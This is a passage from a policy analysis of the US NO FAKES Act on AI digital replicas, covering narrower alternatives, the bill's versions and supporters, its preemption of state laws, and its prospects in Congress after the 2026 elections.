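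Laws on a narrow subject, such as sexual deepfakes, are easier to defend in court. Platforms that ignore the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule already face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to PetaPixel's *Lawmakers Reintroduce 'No Fake Acts' to Restrict AI Deepfakes* (2026). The DEFIANCE Act would also let victims sue the people who make or share sexual deepfakes. The Senate approved it unanimously in January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by November, according to UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill*. Rothman notes that the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, first studied deepfakes in general, then limited its drafting to pornographic ones.

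A deception requirement would address more of the harm. Pennsylvania's criminal statute on forged likenesses and a Washington law on political campaigns both have one. The student could then protect herself with a clear label, but so could someone who sold songs in Drake's cloned voice, so performers would not accept this rule alone. Adding the rule about replacing a performer's work would cover those songs, and *Zacchini* supports that rule better than it supports the current bill.

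A law against replicas that deceive, are sexual or replace paid work would cover all of Lourd's examples and the Balint fake. It would miss a humiliating video of a private person that is labelled as fake, such as one that students make of their teacher. Congress could cover some of these videos too, because the Supreme Court gives less protection to speech on purely private matters. A replica that mocks the teacher's body would probably count as private speech, but one that mocks how she teaches evolution might not.

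## State laws, political support and the path through Congress

The sponsors have kept the broad right in every version of the bill and revised other parts of the text, mostly to meet objections from particular groups. Manatt counts four versions in about three years.

### How the bill changed and who came aboard

| Version | Important features or changes | Whom they helped | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
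| 2023 draft | A right with no limits on licences | Performers and companies that wanted to license replicas | Senators circulated it for discussion |
| July 2024 | Limits on the length and content of licences | Performers who might sign bad contracts | It never left committee |
| April 2025 | Immunity for platforms that quickly remove replicas | Platforms | Google backed it, but it never left committee |
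| May 2026 | Counter-notifications, exemptions for libraries and schools, fixes for music streaming | Uploaders, researchers and music services | EFF still opposed it, and Spotify wanted more changes |
| June 2026 amendment | A defence for coincidental resemblance, and personal signatures for living adults | Game developers and performers | The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it |

The 2024 bill ran out of time in a session crowded with budget negotiations, according to Music Business Worldwide's *NO FAKES Act aimed at cracking down on deepfakes reintroduced* (2025). When the sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM and OpenAI supported them. Google's support was especially useful because its subsidiary YouTube would have to handle many of the complaints. YouTube said it had worked with the record labels' and film studios' trade groups to reach consensus. The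 promise of immunity probably helped win YouTube's support, but YouTube also needs good relations with the labels whose music it carries.

The 2026 changes for streaming services won only partial support. Spotify thanked the sponsors for improving the bill but said there was "still work to do". The Digital Media Association, which represents music streaming companies, also wanted further changes. Senator Blackburn's office quoted both in its press release but listed neither as an endorser. It didn't list Adobe or Amazon either, though they may still support the bill, since a press release is not a complete list of supporters.

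The counter-notification step was a response to groups such as EFF, but it did not persuade them to support the bill. EFF objects to the breadth of the right, which changes to the removal procedure cannot address. Streaming services mostly object to particular duties, which the drafters can rewrite.

### What the supporters would gain

SAG-AFTRA's contracts bind studios and other employers that sign them, but not a stranger who clones an actor's voice for an advertisement. The federal right would apply to both. The bill would also give the union leverage over the studios, because it limits licences to ten years unless they are governed by a union agreement that addresses replicas. A studio that wanted a longer licence would have to negotiate with the union, which could ask for higher pay or a veto over certain uses.

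The Motion Picture Association used to argue that existing law already covered fake advertisements. The bill would give its members a list of permitted uses for documentaries and films about real people, and they could keep showing a finished film after the licence for a replica in it expired. The bill would also protect them from new state laws on replicas in films. The Independent Film & Television Alliance, a trade group for smaller producers, specifically praised this protection.

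The NO FAKES Act would let record labels sue over replicas of artists under exclusive contract to them and get songs in cloned voices removed without going to court. Labels could still remix recordings they own without asking the singer.

YouTube would get a fixed procedure and protection from damages if it followed that procedure. Google also develops AI models, so like OpenAI and IBM, it would benefit from the rule protecting general-purpose AI tools. IBM mainly sells technology to other businesses, so it would have few removal requests to process. OpenAI would have more if it ran a public feed of users' videos.

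AI companies also benefit because the bill does not require them to get permission before training a model on someone's voice or face. David Israelite, who heads the National Music Publishers' Association, endorsed the bill but said that creators still needed protection against unlicensed training. OpenAI and Google would find it much harder to support a bill that included such protection.

Some endorsers' reasons are less commercial. The American Medical Association is worried about fake videos of doctors promoting unproven treatments, and RAINN, which supports survivors of sexual violence, wants victims to be able to act against platforms that host sexual deepfakes. Their support shows that the bill appeals to groups outside Hollywood, although a narrower law could meet both concerns.

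### Who opposes the bill

Opponents of the bill include civil liberties groups, free-market groups and parts of the technology industry. EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology and FIRE oppose it mainly on free speech grounds. Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that works on internet policy, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also oppose it. In *Heavy-Handed Legislation Targets AI-Generated Replicas of Voices and Images*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Tuccille (2025) objected that the previous version threatened speech, anonymity and innovation.

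On 9 June 2026, EFF asked its supporters to tell Congress to reject the bill. A day before the committee vote, Mullin (2026) announced in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that EFF had signed a letter urging senators not to advance it "in its current form". That wording leaves room for negotiation, but the groups that signed want a much narrower law than the sponsors have offered.

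Mitch Glazier, the head of the record labels' trade group, said that "free speech advocates" were among the bill's champions. The list of endorsers includes broadcasters, authors and the American Bar Association, but no organization that works mainly on free speech.

Industry opponents want different things. NetChoice, which also criticized the removal procedure, complained that the bill would not create the uniform national standard its sponsors had promised. The Entertainment Software Association wants more protection for game developers. Congress could satisfy the developers by extending the defence for coincidental resemblance to famous people, but this would not address EFF's objections.

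### The open letter and the polling

*SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) reports that more than 16,000 people had signed the union's open letter calling on Congress to pass the bill by 16 June 2026. The union has roughly 160,000 members, so even if every signer belonged to it, about nine in ten members had not signed. Most of those who didn't sign may agree with the letter or never have seen it. The signatures show that the union can mobilize its members, which matters to senators, but they are a poor measure of public opinion.

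Glazier cited a poll in which 92 percent of Americans were concerned about the effect of AI deepfakes "on our neighbors and culture". He said it also showed "near total support" for a federal law protecting voice and likeness. In his statement, he did not name the pollster or sponsor, or give the date, sample size or question wording.

The result is believable, since few people would say that deepfakes don't worry them. But Glazier's figures don't show whether people prefer this bill to a ban on deceptive replicas. Someone who wants a law against fake advertisements may not want one that also covers a student's harmless film. A more useful poll would describe the bill's removal procedure and exceptions, then ask people whether they prefer it to the narrower ban.

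### Whether there would be one federal rule

Lourd wants a consistent federal standard. The bill's preemption clause, which determines when federal law would displace state law, would go only part of the way. Under the text that the U.S. Senate printed in June, the federal right would displace state claims over a person's voice or likeness if they concern a digital replica "in an expressive work". It would spare three groups of claims:

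- claims regarding a digital replica that already existed under state law on 2 January 2025
- claims under state statutes, of any date, that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas
- claims against suppliers of replica-making tools, if those claims existed on 2 January 2025

The cutoff may be related to California's law on replicas of dead performers, which took effect on 1 January 2025. A cutoff two days earlier would have left that law's status in doubt.

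Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive the NO FAKES Act because it dates from 2024, as Holland & Knight noted. An identical law passed by another state in 2026 would be preempted.

| Claim | Tennessee's 2024 law | An identical law from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A song in a singer's cloned voice | Survives | Displaced |
| A plain advertisement with an actor's replica | Survives | Probably survives, since it is not an expressive work |
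| A fake video of a candidate | Survives | Displaced, because the law does not specifically regulate election replicas |
| A tool for cloning one singer's voice | Survives | Unclear |

The outcome in the last row is unclear because the clause displaces claims about replicas in expressive works, and a tool is not an expressive work. A supplier could argue that Congress would have had no reason to preserve older claims about tools unless it meant to displace newer ones. The new state could protect its rules on candidates by passing a separate election statute, but it could not protect its rules on songs that way.

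Performers in Tennessee would have overlapping federal and state rights. If a singer had sold her Tennessee rights to a company years ago, a producer who wanted to use her replica might need a federal licence from her and permission under state law from the company. Either she or the company could block the project. This would not provide the consistency Lourd asks for, although it would give some performers a second chance to refuse.

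Laws that states amended after the 2 January cutoff are harder to deal with. In December 2025, New York removed the deception requirement from its law on dead performers. An heir could argue that the claim existed before the cutoff and that legislators only adjusted it. A film studio could reply that nobody had a claim over a clearly labelled replica at that time. The studio's argument seems better, but accepting it would require a judge to apply a version of the statute that New York has replaced.

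Similar problems could arise in states without a publicity statute. If a Kansas court first recognized a right of publicity in 2028, it would have to decide whether that right had existed all along. The answer is not obvious, because judges have often described the common law as something they discover rather than make.

Lawyers already disagree about how the bill would affect older laws. Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under Revised NO FAKES Act* says the bill would "largely preempt" the existing patchwork, whereas Holland & Knight emphasizes that existing claims would survive. Holland & Knight's reading is more convincing because the drafters used the words "specifically regulating" for sexual and election replicas but left them out of the exception for older laws. This suggests that the exception also covers general laws, such as New York's Civil Rights Law, which helped the voice actors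 Lehrman and Sage and does not mention digital replicas in its sections on living people.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's office summarizes the clause as preempting "future state laws regulating digital replicas". This is too broad, because states could still regulate advertisements, sexual fakes and election fakes. The word "future" is also slightly misleading. Montana's 2025 law already exists, but it came after the cutoff, so the federal right would displace its claims over films and songs.

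The clause would therefore stop the patchwork of state laws from growing in one area but leave existing laws in place. A national film distributor would have to comply with federal law and the older state laws, but could largely ignore new ones. An advertiser would get less relief because states could keep passing laws about advertisements.

Congress could create one national rule by displacing every state claim over digital replicas. That would simplify the law for companies, but singers in Tennessee would lose the ELVIS Act and voice actors in New York would lose a statute that has already worked in court. It would also be awkward for Blackburn, who represents Tennessee. The Nashville Songwriters Association International, which supports the federal bill as a way to extend the ELVIS Act's protections to the rest of the country, would have less reason to support a bill that displaced those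 protections in Tennessee.

### The White House offer

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating a much larger exchange, according to an Axios report relayed in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The federal government would block state AI regulation for three years in return for Congress passing the NO FAKES Act, age verification rules and the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to protect children. Blackburn was leading the effort to write the package.

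Her spokesperson described its preemption as limited to certain subjects, Roll Call reported. That sounds narrower than a general three-year block, and the difference would have mattered to states with their own AI laws. The block would have covered far more than the NO FAKES Act's own preemption clause, which doesn't cover matters such as the safety testing of AI models.

The offer shows that the White House was prepared to accept the bill but saw it as something to trade. Performers' protections could have depended on a deal about unrelated AI laws. Free speech groups objected to the package, and lawmakers who wanted states to keep regulating AI had a reason to vote against it even if they liked the NO FAKES Act.

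Congress had not passed the package by early December. The Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act separately, eight days after Stan's report. Even many cosponsors may not be enough to move a bill. The Kids Online Safety Act had 73 in the Senate in June, but no committee had taken it up in that Congress.

### Where the bill stood in early December

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June. Manfredi called the decision unanimous, which is fair in that nobody blocked it, but four senators voiced concerns. Because a voice vote does not record how each senator voted, it is weaker evidence of support than a recorded vote would have been.

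The bill is number 446 on the Senate's calendar, so it is available for debate, but Senate leaders do not have to schedule one. Most bills on the calendar never get a debate of their own.

The House has done less. Its version, H.R. 8915, had six Democratic and four Republican sponsors when Representative María Elvira Salazar introduced it on 20 May. The House sent it to its Judiciary Committee the same day. *Legislative Tracker* (2026), from IPO, an association of intellectual property owners, still listed it there on 12 August. A House subcommittee took testimony on the subject, but there is no sign that the full committee has voted on the bill.

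There is no sign that either chamber has acted on the bill since Lourd's essay appeared on 21 November. Congress was away for Thanksgiving for part of that time. It returned to other urgent business, including government funding that expires on 12 December, according to National Law Review's *The Beltway Buzz* (2026).

### What it would take to pass

The quickest way through the Senate is *unanimous consent*, in which a bill passes without a recorded vote if no senator objects. This can work even in a tense session. Goldberg's *Senate Passes Ali Revival Act by Unanimous Consent* describes how the Senate used it on 19 November to pass a boxing bill that Ted Cruz had steered through his committee. No Democrat objected, although Democrats had boycotted a meeting of the same committee the day before.

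The NO FAKES Act is harder to pass because Cruz has already objected to it on the Senate floor. The sponsors would have to satisfy him, Mike Lee and anyone else with doubts. A broader exclusion for expressive works might help, but record labels could then object that the exclusion protected songs in cloned voices.

Without unanimous consent, the sponsors would need floor time and probably 60 votes to end debate. They might well get the votes, since the bill's 16 sponsors include eight from each party. Floor time would be harder to get, because opponents can make the Senate spend several days on a single bill, and Republican leaders have only a few weeks left in control to pass their own priorities and confirm nominees.

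The sponsors could also try to add the text to a bill that Congress has to pass. Lawmakers were trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But negotiators tend to leave out additions that could lose the bill votes, and the NO FAKES Act has opponents among the usual allies of both parties.

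The House would then have to pass exactly the same text. Its leaders could bring the Senate's bill directly to the floor without first finishing work on H.R. 8915. If they used *suspension of the rules*, a fast procedure that allows no amendments, the bill would need a two-thirds majority, or 290 votes if all 435 members voted.

The DEFIANCE Act, the bill on sexual deepfakes, has been waiting for a House vote since January, which shows how a bill can stall at this stage. The Senate passed an earlier version unanimously in 2024. Speaker Mike Johnson's office did not respond to a question about the delay, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. If House leaders would not make time for a narrow bill that no senator had blocked, they may not make time for the broader and more disputed NO FAKES Act.

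Finally, President Trump would have to sign the bill or let it become law without his signature. An unsigned bill normally becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, but it dies if Congress's adjournment prevents him from returning it. If the NO FAKES Act reached him just before Christmas, it might therefore need his signature. The White House's June offer suggests he would sign, but it came with a condition that this bill alone would not meet.

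All of this would have to happen before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Cruz's objection and the lack of progress in the House make that unlikely, but it is possible because leaders can move a bill through both chambers in a few days if they agree on it.

### A new attempt under a Democratic Congress

If the bill lapses, its supporters could reuse the June text and avoid some of the negotiation. But the sponsors took about nine months to get from the 2024 bill to the 2025 version, and another 13 months to produce the next one.

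They will also have lost several of the bill's most experienced advocates. Of the four senators who led the 2025 and 2026 versions, only Chris Coons would be left to lead the next one.

| Senator | Party | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Republican | Elected governor of Tennessee |
| Amy Klobuchar | Democrat | Elected governor of Minnesota |
| Thom Tillis | Republican | Did not run again |
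| Dick Durbin | Democrat | Did not run again |
| Bill Cassidy | Republican | Lost his primary |
| Katie Britt, James Lankford, Rick Scott | Republican | Seats not on the ballot in 2026 |
| Richard Blumenthal, Mazie Hirono, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin, Peter Welch | Democrat | Seats not on the ballot in 2026 |
| Chris Coons | Democrat | Seat on the ballot in 2026, in safely Democratic Delaware |
| Bill Hagerty, Ashley Moody | Republican | Seats on the ballot in 2026 |

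Blackburn can still work on the bill until the session ends. She plans to keep her Senate seat until she becomes governor in January, which would also let her choose her interim replacement, according to WPLN News' *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin* (2026). She could pick someone who supports the bill. The appointee would serve until the November 2028 election, according to Skinner's *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (2026). But a new senator would not have her influence over other Republicans or her contacts in the White House.

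The Democrats' victory in November makes up for some of these losses. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Half of the bill's Senate sponsors and most of its House sponsors are Democrats. Coons should find it easier to get floor time from his own party's leaders than from Republican ones.

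Every House sponsor was up for re-election in November. Whether or not Salazar returns, a Democrat such as Madeleine Dean, the bill's other House leader, would be the natural choice to introduce it. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who sponsored the bill, is due to co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which could help keep the bill bipartisan.

Even with 56 seats and every member voting together, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. Britt, Lankford and Scott would provide three. But Alex Padilla, a Democrat, had reservations about the June text, so Coons could not count on every vote in his own party. Cruz, Lee and Schmitt will still be in the Senate and able to block unanimous consent.

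The bill would also have to compete for attention. Lau and colleagues reported that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That gives Democrats a reason to act on AI, but not necessarily on replicas. Many Democrats have promised to investigate technology companies, the administration's chip exports and its use of surveillance, and several other AI bills are waiting.

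The change of power makes another deal like the White House's June offer less likely, because Democrats would have less need to accept a block on state AI laws to get the NO FAKES Act to the floor. Trump could still demand that block in return for his signature, and Democrats alone would not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

States may keep passing laws on replicas, including the six where Democrats gained full control of government in November. If Coons reintroduced the bill with the same cutoff of 2 January 2025, it would displace more than two years of state claims over films and songs. Each new state law would give someone a reason to ask for a later cutoff, and a later cutoff would leave national companies with more rules to check.
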